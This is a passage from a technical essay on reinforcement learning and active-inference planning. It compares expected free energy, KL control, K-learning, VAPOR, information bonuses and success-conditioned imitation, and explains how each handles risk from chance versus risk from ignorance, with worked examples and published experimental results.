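The first entropy appears twice because noisy observations both raise ambiguity and reduce novelty. The last entropy has a minus sign, so minimising the total favours random transitions. Nuijten and Lukashchuk had named the version with only this last term "Maximum Ambiguity" planning. According to the UAI paper, proper EFE planning over policies also needs the planning correction, which removes the entropy of the actions.

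### A grid with a dangerous shortcut

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, turned the factors into an algorithm. Their model has no unknown $\theta$, so novelty drops out and only the action factor and the observation factor $\tilde p(s)$ remain. To deal with the circular definition, the algorithm alternates between factors and beliefs:

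1. Start from uninformative beliefs about future states, observations and actions.
2. Compute both factors from the current beliefs.
3. Hold the factors fixed and update the beliefs by message passing.
4. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Without the factors, the same procedure is KL control.

In the first test, the agent had to cross a grid with noisy observations. The shortest path included cells where moves had random results and could drop the agent into a sink, while a longer path avoided those cells. Reaching the goal earned 1 and ending in a sink earned −1. Over 100 episodes, the EFE agent took the longer path and earned 1.00 every time. KL control averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

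If every episode ended with 1, 0 or −1, these figures mean that KL control reached the goal in about 43% of episodes, fell into a sink in 21%, and did neither in 36%. Almost half of its shortfall therefore came from episodes in which it did neither, and optimism about the shortcut does not explain those.

Nuijten and colleagues attribute the EFE agent's caution to epistemic priors that "penalize uncertainty in transitions". This explanation has two problems. First, the agent knew all the transition probabilities, so the danger was aleatoric and no observation could have reduced it. Second, the action factor rewards uncertain transitions.

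### The coin toss under expected free energy

None of these papers applies its objective to a plain gamble, but the toss on the risky route needs only a few lines. At $\lambda=0.25$, rewards of 1 and −1 correspond to preferences of 0.9997 and 0.0003. The agent knows that the coin is fair and will see how it lands, so ambiguity and novelty are zero. KL control gives the toss a cost of

$$\min_q\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P\hat p)=-\log\sum_s P(s)\,\hat p(s)\approx0.69$$

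The EFE-based free energy adds risk and complexity. If the planner may choose its beliefs about the toss freely, the cost is

$$\min_q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)\big\}=-2\log\sum_s\sqrt{P(s)\,\hat p(s)}\approx0.66$$

If the planner must use the true probabilities, complexity is zero and the cost is just the EFE, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat p)\approx3.31$. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the toss's score when it is based on true expected reward. The odds include the usual penalty for exact moves.

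| Objective | Cost of toss (nats) | Forecast chance of good toss | Equivalent sure reward | Odds of the risky route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 0.69 | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 8 to 1 |
| EFE-based free energy, free beliefs | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 8.3 to 1 |
| EFE, true transitions | 3.31 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.59 to 1 |
| Expected reward, true transitions | 4.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 to 1 |

With free beliefs, the epistemic factors make the gamble look only slightly better. For an all-or-nothing goal with success probability $p$, they change nothing, since both objectives give a cost of $-\log p$.

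Holding the transitions to the model makes the toss unattractive, even if the planner places no value on information. This correction works slightly better without the EFE, which still assigns the toss a value of 0.17 because it counts the unpredictability of the outcome as a benefit. Most of the published planners belong in the second row. In the Reactivity Maze, for instance, Nuijten and colleagues optimise the transition beliefs together with the policy.

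### What made the agent take the long way round?

The 2025 algorithm does not minimise this free energy directly, because it computes its factors from the previous round's beliefs. For a single toss, this delay makes no real difference. The beliefs are uninformative in the first round, so the factors affect all plans equally and the result is KL control, which forecasts a good toss with probability 0.9997. That forecast has an entropy of only 0.003 nats, so in the second round the action factor lowers the cost of the toss from 0.693 to 0.690, where it stays in later rounds.

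In a whole grid, the rounds might still fail to converge. Nuijten and colleagues have no proof that they do converge, and they warn that the identity behind the algorithm does not hold while the factors and the beliefs come from different rounds. Nuijten and Lukashchuk later described the scheme as a linearisation of the true scheme. In the 2025 paper's plotted example, the free energy rises before it levels off. The paper attributes the rise to the Bethe approximation, which builds the free energy from local distributions, and treats the levelling off as a sign of convergence.

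However, a flat free-energy curve is weak evidence about the agent's behaviour. In a later maze experiment with a different optimiser, the free energy seemed to settle after about 500 steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 before it solved the maze every time.

The observation factor is a more likely cause. It favours cells where the agent can tell what it is seeing, and its effect can be large. With 25 equally likely readings, the penalty for a completely uninformative observation is $\log 25$, or 3.2 nats, compared with 2.8 nats for two extra moves among four options. If the dangerous path was also harder to see, this factor alone could have made the agent avoid it. The experiment switched on both factors together, so it cannot show which one mattered.

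Later tests gave similar results. The UAI paper includes a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with two hidden holes in one of 15 possible layouts. The agent slips on 10% of its moves, and it can use a step to scan, which makes its hole sensors almost perfect from then on. Over 1,000 episodes, the planning correction alone succeeded 54.5% of the time, and adding only the transition entropy did no better, at 50.0%. The 2025 algorithm, which also has the observation factor, succeeded in 95.6% of episodes because it learned to scan.

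*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) tested the two kinds of danger separately. In a maze with a patch of fog, the direct route through the fog takes four steps and the clear route takes eight. An EFE planner that had an accurate model of the maze took the clear route on all 30 runs. A planner with only the planning correction entered the fog and reached the goal on 18.

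Waldeck's second maze offers a gamble with an even chance of success and a longer detour that always works. When the agent knew all the probabilities, the planning correction was enough. A planner with that correction and no interest in information took the detour in all 300 episodes, exactly like the EFE planner. Without the correction, the agent gambled and reached the goal in 146. (Success on either route leads to the same goal, so this maze cannot reveal whether the corrected planner would still overvalue a gamble against a smaller sure reward.)

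The original stochastic grid experiment compared the EFE agent only with uncorrected KL control, so it doesn't show whether the planning correction alone would have done as well.

### Gambles that information can remove

The evidence that these planners seek information is much stronger. In the T-maze of Nuijten and colleagues, one arm holds a reward and the other a penalty, and a cue at a third location shows which arm holds the reward. All moves work as intended. KL control chose the rewarded arm in 48% of 200 episodes, and the planning correction raised this only to 52%. Neither agent ever visited the cue. The agent with the epistemic priors visited it in every episode and always chose the rewarded arm.

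Choosing an arm blindly has the same odds as the coin toss, but the uncertainty is epistemic. The reward is already in one of the arms, so a planner that looks first can always choose the right one.

The Reactivity Maze adapts the knob environment of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. The correct goal is one of two locations, worth 1, and the other costs 1. Moves again work reliably only at the knob's highest setting, but at lower settings the agent increasingly falls into a safe state worth 0.33. The cue shows which goal is correct but then sends the agent to a random location, so the right next move depends on where it lands. Nuijten and de Vries repeated the experiment with a slightly smaller penalty on visiting the cue. The first run had 200 episodes and the second 100:

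| Method | Correct goal, first run | Safe state, first run | Correct goal, second run | Safe state, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Planning correction | 17% | 64% | 44% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| EFE of fixed action sequences | 61% | 21% | 12% | 46% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 94% | 6% | 95% | 0% |

KL control never gambled here, despite its reputation for optimism. One likely reason is that it gives more weight to outcomes that many action sequences can produce. With the knob turned down, almost any move leads to the safe state, whereas only one navigation action leads from a given location to a given goal.

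The planning correction made the agent gamble more. In the second run it never took the safe option and averaged −0.12, below the 0.33 that KL control received every time. This is expected if the corrected planner is still risk-seeking, since at any temperature below about 1.4 a risk-seeking planner values an even chance of 1 or −1 above a sure 0.33.

The agent with epistemic priors avoided that gamble by visiting the cue, after which the correct goal was worth 1 with certainty. Its success does not show how it would treat a gamble that no cue could resolve.

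### Using what the cue reveals

Visiting the cue is useful only if the agent's later actions can depend on what it learns there. Nuijten and de Vries tested this by keeping the epistemic priors but making future actions independent of future states and of the goal's location. The agent still visited the cue in every episode but reached the correct goal in only 1% of them.

Fixed action sequences cannot respond to the cue either, so the planner that scored them by EFE visited it in only 66% of episodes in the first run and 55% in the second. Sophisticated Inference can respond because it searches a tree of possible observations and chooses an action at each branch, and it visited the cue in every episode of both runs. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that its advantage comes from plans that respond to events and does not require a tree search.

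In DoorKey-8x8, the key-and-door task, the planning correction raised the success rate from 4% to 89%. With the epistemic priors, the agent also succeeded 89% of the time, but it took about 31 steps on average instead of 27. The key and door come into view as the agent moves around, so it has little need to search for information.

Nuijten and colleagues' objective with epistemic priors lacks the planning correction but did just as well, so the correction cannot be the only remedy for KL control's failure here. This contradicts their inference from that failure that the correction is necessary.

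An earlier test on a smaller door-and-key grid showed a modest benefit from the 2025 algorithm. Over 200 episodes, the average reward rose from 0.82 to 0.92, and the agent first saw the key after 1.3 steps instead of 2.0.

### Clear observations and useful ones

An observation can be clear without being informative, and the three grid worlds in the UAI paper separate these two properties. On the frozen lake, a scan improves all later observations, so reducing ambiguity is reason enough to scan. In the other two worlds, looking improves only a single reading and is useful only for what the agent learns.

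RockSample has three rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less accurate from farther away. The reward is 2 for picking up a good rock, −3 for picking up a bad one, and 1 for leaving the grid. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster. A breeze indicates that a pit is nearby but not where it is, and a scan sharpens the warnings for one step.

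| Planner | Frozen lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and transition entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| 2025 algorithm | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full EFE-based planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The 2025 algorithm performs as well as the full planner on the lake, but elsewhere it performs only as well as the planning correction because it has no novelty term. This supports the idea that its behaviour in the stochastic grid came from a preference for clear observations.

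The transition entropy helped in Wumpus World, but in the two episodes that Nuijten and colleagues illustrate, this agent wandered without much direction, running out of time in one and falling into a pit in the other. This behavior looks more like an attraction to varied futures than like caution. The agent's calculations were also the least stable, converging from at most 40% of the tested starting points at any setting. The transition and observation terms have opposite effects on the free energy, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply, and Nuijten and colleagues had to tune the update size separately for each method and environment.

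RockSample comes closest to a test of bad gambles. Picking up an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, and none of the planners in the table did this. The full planner checked the rocks first and collected 98.7% of the good ones, close to the best possible average of 4. The other planners also avoided the bad gamble, so valuing information helped by making good opportunities recognisable.

### Would an ordinary planner look too?

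A planner needs no special bonus to value information if it maximises expected reward and anticipates how the agent will respond to later observations. In the T-maze, visiting the cue raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. In RockSample, a check made while standing on a rock is always correct, so checking before taking the gamble raises its expected reward from −0.5 to 1.

None of these experiments includes such a planner. Sophisticated Inference anticipates its responses to observations, but its objective also contains the epistemic terms. The planners without those terms could not work out the cue's value. In the first run of the Reactivity Maze, later actions could depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown. In the second, later actions could depend on the goal's true location whether or not the agent had visited the cue, so visiting it seemed to add nothing.

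The experiments therefore show that a planner that ignores the usefulness of observations can benefit from a bonus for them. They leave open whether the bonus improves on a planner that calculates this usefulness directly.

The two can also disagree, because novelty counts information that the agent will never use. Learning the answer to a question with two equally likely answers is worth $\log2$, or 0.69 nats. At $\lambda=1$, the planner would give up as much as 0.69 units of reward to learn it, even if the answer could not affect any later decision.

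### When exploring is the gamble

An agent that wants information may take chances to get it. Waldeck reran the maze with the detour, using an agent that did not know where the detour's doors led. The agent's initial model treated all 20 cells as equally likely destinations, which gave the detour a 26.5% chance of reaching the goal in time, compared with 50% for the known gamble.

A planner with only the planning correction took the known gamble in all 300 episodes and reached the goal in about 146 of them. Since it never opened a door, it never learned that the detour was safe. The EFE planner took the detour from the first episode and reached the goal every time. It had initially estimated that the detour had worse odds than the gamble, and it succeeded because Waldeck had built a maze in which the unknown route was safe.

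In a further test, Waldeck froze the agent's beliefs about the doors so that it could never learn where they led, and the EFE planner still took the detour in all 300 episodes. This suggests that the chance to learn was not its only reason for taking the detour. Waldeck calls the behavior "entropy-following", because the most uncertain moves happened to be on the safe route.

In the foggy maze, exploration made the EFE planner less reliable at first. Every cell was equally unfamiliar to begin with, so the planner walked into the fog to learn about it. It began to reach the goal reliably after about 30 episodes and succeeded in 96 of the first 100. Its mistakes did little harm because a lost agent only bumped into walls.

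When the agent kept the penalty on ambiguity but lost the novelty term, it bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes, because every place it had not visited seemed maximally ambiguous.

Waldeck lists being able to survive exploration as one of the conditions for the method to have an advantage. If one of the unfamiliar doors had opened onto a pit, the agent would have started with the same model and been just as strongly drawn to that door.

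## When is optimism useful?

Optimism is useful when a disappointing result changes what the agent expects next time. If an agent overrates an option it has never tried, it will discover the mistake by trying it. But an agent that overrates a coin toss can go on losing forever, because each toss is as uncertain as the last.

Suppose a machine has two arms, and in each round the agent can pull one of them or collect a sure 0.5. The first arm tosses a fair coin on every pull and pays 1 or −1. The second arm pays the same amount on every pull, either 1 or −1, and the agent considers both equally likely. The odds for a single pull are the same on either arm, so at $\lambda=0.25$ the exponential average is 0.83 for both, and an optimistic planner prefers either arm to the sure reward.

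Over 100 rounds, an agent that keeps pulling the first arm earns 0 on average, 50 less than it would get by always taking the sure reward. With the second arm, the agent learns from one pull what the arm will always pay. If the arm pays 1, the agent keeps pulling and earns 100. If it pays −1, the agent takes the sure reward from then on and ends with 48.5. The average of these two outcomes is about 74.

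As with the cue in the T-maze, a planner can account for the value of this trial without optimism. If it maximises expected reward over all the rounds, it tries the second arm whenever more than three rounds remain. In larger problems this calculation is rarely feasible, because the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Optimism takes less computation, but it is a crude substitute because the optimistic planner pulls the second arm even in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns.

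### Why control as inference can fail to explore

KL control is optimistic, but O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that the usual form of control as inference does not explore well because it ignores epistemic uncertainty. It averages an unknown reward over the agent's beliefs before applying the exponential. If the agent thinks an action is equally likely to always give a reward of 2 or always give −2, the method treats it the same as an action that always gives 0.

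Their example problem has $N$ actions, and the agent chooses one per episode. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. The agent is judged by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start.

The best strategy is to try action 2 once. Its regret is 0 if the action gives a reward of 2, and 3 if it gives −2, so the average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2 because it may choose action 1 for a few rounds before it tries action 2.

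Soft Q-learning, which learns values for the soft Bellman backup, does much worse. With ten actions, payoffs of 0.999 for the inferior ones and $\lambda=0.25$, it tries action 2 about once in 490 episodes. A higher temperature makes its choices more random, but even choosing completely at random would pick action 2 only one time in ten. Even at the best temperature, its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

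The problem is worse when a discovery takes several steps. In DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, the agent descends one row of a square grid at each step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right every time. An agent that explores by choosing randomly needs exponentially more episodes as the grid grows. O'Donoghue and colleagues confirmed this for soft Q-learning, both with tables of values and with neural networks. They acknowledge that such methods can do extremely well on tasks where exploration is not the main difficulty.

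### Applying the exponential to beliefs

K-learning, from O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, reverses the order of the two operations. It applies the exponential to each value an action might have, and then averages over the agent's beliefs:

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}\Big[\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, which is fixed but unknown to the agent. In the ten-action problem at $\lambda=0.25$, this formula gives action 2 a value of 1.83, and the agent chooses it 75% of the time instead of 0.2%. After one trial, that value becomes exactly 2 or −2, and no optimism remains. K-learning's average regret on this problem is at most 2.2.

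If action 2 instead paid 2 or −2 with equal probability on every pull, and the agent knew this, its $Q^*$ would be 0 with certainty. The K-learner would almost never choose action 2. Exact KL control would choose it with probability 75% in every episode, and lose 1 on average each time it did.

In longer problems this average is hard to compute, so K-learning uses an upper bound that it can calculate by working backwards:

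$$K(s,a)=\bar R(s,a)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda\,(n(s,a)+1)}+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{K(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The bars mark averages under the agent's current beliefs, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma^2$ is a constant large enough to cover its uncertainty about rewards and transitions. Without the second term, this is the soft Bellman backup with an entropy bonus. The second term is the variance premium, applied here to the variance of the agent's beliefs, which shrinks with each trial. The planner takes an ordinary average over next states, so it does not assume good luck.

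The temperature falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$ over $t$ episodes. A falling temperature makes a KL-control planner more reckless, but in K-learning the premium becomes proportional to $\sqrt t/n$. The premium fades for an action that the agent tries in a steady share of episodes, because $n$ grows as fast as $t$, but it grows for a neglected action until the agent tries it again. O'Donoghue proves that, with this schedule, average regret over $T$ steps grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

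The temperature can also be tuned automatically. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a game in which one player looks for the policy with the highest optimistic value and the other chooses the temperature that minimizes that value. The result is the least optimism that still gives an upper bound on what the agent could achieve.

Exploration also changes which direction of the KL divergence is appropriate. Using the M-projection to fit a policy to the posterior over successful futures brings back the bias towards lucky outcomes. But O'Donoghue and colleagues prefer the M-projection when the target is the agent's own probability that each action is best. The policy must then give some probability to every action that might be best, whereas the opposite direction would let it ignore some of them permanently.

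### A temperature for every action

K-learning uses one temperature for the whole problem. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) introduces VAPOR, which uses a separate temperature for each action in each state. VAPOR approximates the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there.

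A chain of states shows why the state matters as well as the action. At each state, the agent can leave for no reward or move right for a tiny penalty. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, the same in every episode, and the agent considers both equally likely. Leaving and moving right are therefore each optimal with probability one half. An agent that chooses with these probabilities at every state needs about a million episodes to reach the end if it is 20 moves away.

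This agent moves right a few times and then leaves, which is not the best choice in either possible world. If the last state gives a reward of 1, the agent should go all the way, and if the reward is −1, it should leave at once. A consistent agent that has moved right once should continue, because the first move makes sense only if the reward is 1. An agent that follows this rule reaches the end in two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling. VAPOR reaches it in the first episode.

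Let $d$ be the probability that VAPOR's plan takes a certain action in a certain state, and let $\sigma$ measure the agent's uncertainty about the reward there. VAPOR adds to the average reward the bonus

$$\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}-\tau\log d\Big\}=\sigma\sqrt{-2\log d}$$

where $\tau$ is the local temperature. The first term in braces is the premium for uncertainty and the second encourages random behaviour. When the agent knows the reward, $\sigma$ is zero and both disappear, so the agent stops experimenting there even if it is still learning elsewhere. (Uncertainty about transitions enters as additional uncertainty about rewards.)

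VAPOR has a regret bound of the same order as K-learning, but Tarbouriech and colleagues found that it solved large DeepSea grids in fewer episodes than either K-learning or Thompson sampling. They also tested a simplified version for neural networks on 57 Atari games. It matched a standard agent's peak score in about half as many frames, and matched the peak score of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many.

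### How fast should curiosity fade?

An agent that explores for information can also stop too early. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare the information an agent expects from one more trial with the likely error in its value estimates. After $N$ trials, the expected gain shrinks as $1/N$, but the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

A coin that wins or loses 1 with an unknown probability illustrates the difference. The table assumes that the agent begins with all probabilities equally likely and then sees equal numbers of wins and losses:

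| Tosses seen | Typical error in mean payoff | Information from next toss (nats) | Square root of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0049 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

Between 100 and 10,000 tosses, the error falls by a factor of ten and the information by a factor of a hundred, so a bonus proportional to information becomes too small to offset the error. If the best action has had a run of bad results, its estimated value plus the bonus may fall below the value of an inferior action. The agent then stops trying it and never sees the results that would correct the estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen in a problem with four states and two actions. There is at least a 1 in 24 chance that the agent takes the best action only a limited number of times, however many episodes follow. A larger fixed weight on information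 only raises that limit.

This makes regret grow linearly with the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode never disappears. Active inference and control as inference also have linear regret if they sample actions at a fixed temperature, but for the opposite reason. They give every action at least a minimum probability, so they keep taking actions already known to be worse.

Expected free energy favors varied future states, and Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can lead to linear regret even in an agent that already knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

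Their correction replaces the information gain with its square root. Up to a smaller term, the new bonus is

$$2\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sqrt{\ell\times\text{information gain}}$$

where $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$ is the range of values among the possible next states and $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor. The range converts nats into units of reward. The corrected agent always takes the action with the highest total, and its regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. (Their agents may treat groups of states as one, and this rate requires the grouping to lose nothing relevant.)

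*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that minimise expected free energy have bounded cumulative regret if they are curious enough. This seems to contradict Kandemir and Çelikok's negative result, but the two can be compatible because the negative result assumes that the weight on information does not grow with the number of episodes. Kandemir and Çelikok calculate that the weight on an uncorrected bonus must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) also adjusts the weight during learning, raising it when useful information is scarce compared with the expected loss and lowering it as the agent's beliefs settle.

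### When the goal can change

The square-root correction restores exploration, but it does not beat established methods when the reward function stays the same. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with Bayes-UCBVI, which estimates an action's value for the current goal near the top of the range that the agent's beliefs allow. The information bonus instead covers errors in the entire distribution over next states, including errors that don't affect the goal. The correction's regret bound is therefore larger by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action.

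The extra coverage is useful when someone chooses new goals after looking at the agent's data. By chance, the data may make some outcomes seem less likely than they are, and a new goal might reward those outcomes. A range that is reliable for any goal fixed in advance can fail for such a goal, and Bayes-UCBVI may then stop trying the best action. Its regret over $K$ episodes can be as high as $K/\ln K$, which is almost linear. The corrected agent, starting from a uniform prior, keeps its regret near $\sqrt K$.

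This advantage has limits. With $S$ states, the corrected agent's regret can be about $\sqrt S$ times what it would be with a fixed goal. Older methods that maintain a confidence region for the whole transition distribution also handle changing goals. The difficulty doesn't arise when goals are fixed before learning starts. Kandemir and Çelikok's comparison changes the agents' priors as well as their bonuses. They suggest that the result matters for agents that set their own goals from experience.

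### Optimism as a search method

Optimism can also help a planner before the agent acts. In trajectory optimisation, an algorithm starts with a poor sequence of controls and improves it in simulation, where a bad guess wastes computing time but does no damage.

Watson and Peters describe an inference method for this task in which a single parameter determines both how strongly the algorithm favours the desired trajectory and how risk-seeking the solution is. The algorithm re-estimates this parameter after every round. Watson and Peters argue that risk-seeking is useful here because it drives the search greedily towards the goal, but that it is seldom desirable otherwise.

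Their experiments do not isolate this benefit. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, their best controllers came from planning as if there were no noise. For the pendulum, the middle 80% of costs ranged from 12,800 to 17,100, compared with 13,500 to 21,500 when the same method included noise in its planning. A planner that ignores noise cannot rely on lucky noise, so these results provide little evidence about optimism toward random outcomes. They do suggest using one setting to help the search and a separate one to evaluate the finished plan.

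### Separate settings for chance and ignorance

The two-armed machine requires optimism about one arm and not the other, which no single risk parameter can provide. Let $\theta$ again stand for the unknown facts, and let $X$ be the payoff. A planner can apply one tilt, $\kappa$, to chance and another, $\omega$, to ignorance:

$$\frac1\omega\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\omega}{\kappa}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa X}\,\big|\,\theta\big]\Big)\Big]$$

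The inner average covers the randomness that would remain if the agent knew $\theta$, and the outer average covers its beliefs about $\theta$. A tilt of zero again means an ordinary average. If $\omega=\kappa$, the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel, leaving a single exponential average over all payoffs. The planner then cannot distinguish the arms:

| Tilt for chance $\kappa$ | Tilt for ignorance $\omega$ | Value of coin-toss arm | Value of unknown fixed arm |
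|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −4 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 |
| −4 | 4 | −0.83 | 0.83 |

When a sure reward of 0.5 is available, only the last two planners avoid the coin and test the unknown arm. The planner in the third row is cautious about everything, so it never learns whether the unknown arm is good.

The right sign for $\omega$ depends on the situation. Robust control uses a negative $\omega$, which makes sense when a failed trial would be disastrous or when too few rounds remain for the agent to benefit from a discovery. The tilt applied to chance outcomes does not depend on how much the agent still has to learn.

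Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, separate reward from uncertainty in a different way. They add a yes-or-no variable for "uncertain" to control as inference. The planner's reward for an action then becomes

$$(1-p_U)\,R+p_U\,E$$

where $E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the action and $p_U$ is the probability of "uncertain", which grows with $E$. Most methods add a bonus to the estimated reward, but Ma and Lee object that the estimate itself is unreliable at first. Their formula gives it little weight until the agent has gathered evidence. They prove that the method's regret is close to the best possible for long runs.

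### Telling the two apart in a learned model

These methods all need to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Ma and Lee give a formula that measures it in nats:

$$H\big[\text{average prediction}\big]-\text{average of }H\big[\text{prediction given }\theta\big]$$

Both arms of the machine have the same average prediction, an even chance of 1 or −1, which has an entropy of 0.69. Knowing everything about the coin arm would leave that entropy unchanged, so the difference is zero. Knowing everything about the fixed arm would reduce the entropy to zero, so the difference is 0.69.

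A model that predicts only the next payoff cannot make this calculation, because it gives the same forecast for both arms. The arms differ in how successive payoffs are related, since two pulls of the fixed arm always give the same payoff, while two pulls of the coin-toss arm do so half the time. A learned model therefore has to represent how its forecast would change after an observation.

Neural networks usually do this only approximately. One common method trains several networks on the same data and uses their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues used 20 networks in their tests. The measure can be too low, because the networks may agree about a situation that none of them has seen, or too high, because each may have fitted the noise in a small sample differently. In his 2023 paper, O'Donoghue calls accurate uncertainty estimates from deep networks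 a "holy grail" of the field.

An agent can explore in the wrong places even when its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studies arms whose average payoffs drift over time and whose individual payoffs are noisy. Drift and noise both make the agent less certain of an arm's current average. But drift makes exploring more valuable because there is always something new to learn, while noise makes it less valuable because the agent learns less from each observation.

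In a test with four arms that differed mainly in noise, an agent that never explored had a regret of 85. Thompson sampling had a higher regret, 105, as did a standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty, at 100. Both kept returning to the noisiest arms, where they learned little. Piray's method, which accounts for the source of the uncertainty, had the lowest regret, 74.

Piray derived that method from control as inference, but used a probability of success that levels off at high rewards instead of growing exponentially. The exponential version has simpler equations, but it could not distinguish noise from drift and did worse than a method that didn't explore.

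The agent also has to estimate noise and drift together, because either can explain the same variation in payoffs. It can distinguish them because drift leaves a pattern over time, while noise is unrelated from one pull to the next. When Piray prevented an agent from updating its noise estimate, the agent attributed the extra variation to drift and explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both.

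## Do policies learned from successful outcomes have the same bias?

A policy that imitates successful trajectories weights each action by its true chance of success, so it does not overrate a gamble when every outcome is either a success or a failure. The bias returns when outcomes have different rewards and the selection favours the highest ones.

Imitating success is popular because it is simple. An agent follows a behaviour policy $\pi_0$, keeps the trajectories that succeeded, and trains a new policy to predict the actions in them. Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes how this procedure goes by many names, including rejection sampling for language models and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

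### What imitation learns

Training minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ over the successful trajectories. The policy that minimises it takes each action in each state as often as that action occurs there in those trajectories. Bayes' rule gives the same policy when only success counts, $\pi_+(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,S(s,a)/S(s)$, where $S(s,a)$ is the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_0$, and $S(s)$ is its average over actions drawn from $\pi_0$.

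In the two-route example, with only the +1 ending counted as success, the policy therefore still chooses the risky route eight times as often as the safe one. But it makes every later move correctly, so it succeeds in 56% of attempts, compared with 3.5% for the default policy. Always taking the safe route would raise its success rate to 100%.

Russo warns against confusing the states in successful recordings with those the new policy will visit. Choosing recordings by their success also favors "lucky draws", which the policy cannot recreate.

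### A guaranteed but cautious improvement

Imitating success never lowers the success rate. If the agent chooses one action with $\pi_+$ and then returns to $\pi_0$, its chance of success is

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,\frac{S(s,a)^2}{S(s)}=S(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(S(s,a)\big)}{S(s)}$$

where the variance is over the actions of $\pi_0$. Dividing the gain by $S(s)$ gives the relative improvement, $\mathrm{Var}(S(s,a))/S(s)^2$, which Russo calls the action influence. It is large when the choice of action matters a great deal and zero when it makes no difference. Russo proves that an agent that keeps following $\pi_+$ improves by at least this much. At the start of the two routes the influence is 2.2, which guarantees a success rate of at least 11%. The actual rate is 56% because the later moves improve as well.

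The action influence also equals the $\chi^2$ divergence between the policies,

$$\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi_+(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}-1\Big)^2$$

Russo uses this to identify the optimisation problem that imitation solves. Among policies within a certain $\chi^2$ distance of $\pi_0$, the new policy has the largest gain in success, if we ignore changes in which states the agent visits. The maximum distance is the average action influence over the states in successful trajectories, so it depends on the data.

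The $\chi^2$ distance penalises large increases in rare actions much more than KL divergence does. For a fixed budget, the highest probability that a policy can give to an action that originally had probability $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$ under $\chi^2$, but to $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. Imitation therefore rarely makes a risky change, but it may barely change the policy. In Russo's example, one arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

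A designer can detect this failure without running the new policy by measuring how much it differs from the old one on the recorded successes. Collecting new trajectories and repeating the update brings further gains, but Russo notes that progress could stall if the policy stops trying some actions. If the agent collects new data after every small training step, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that follows the gradient of the expected success rate.

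### Where return thresholds go wrong

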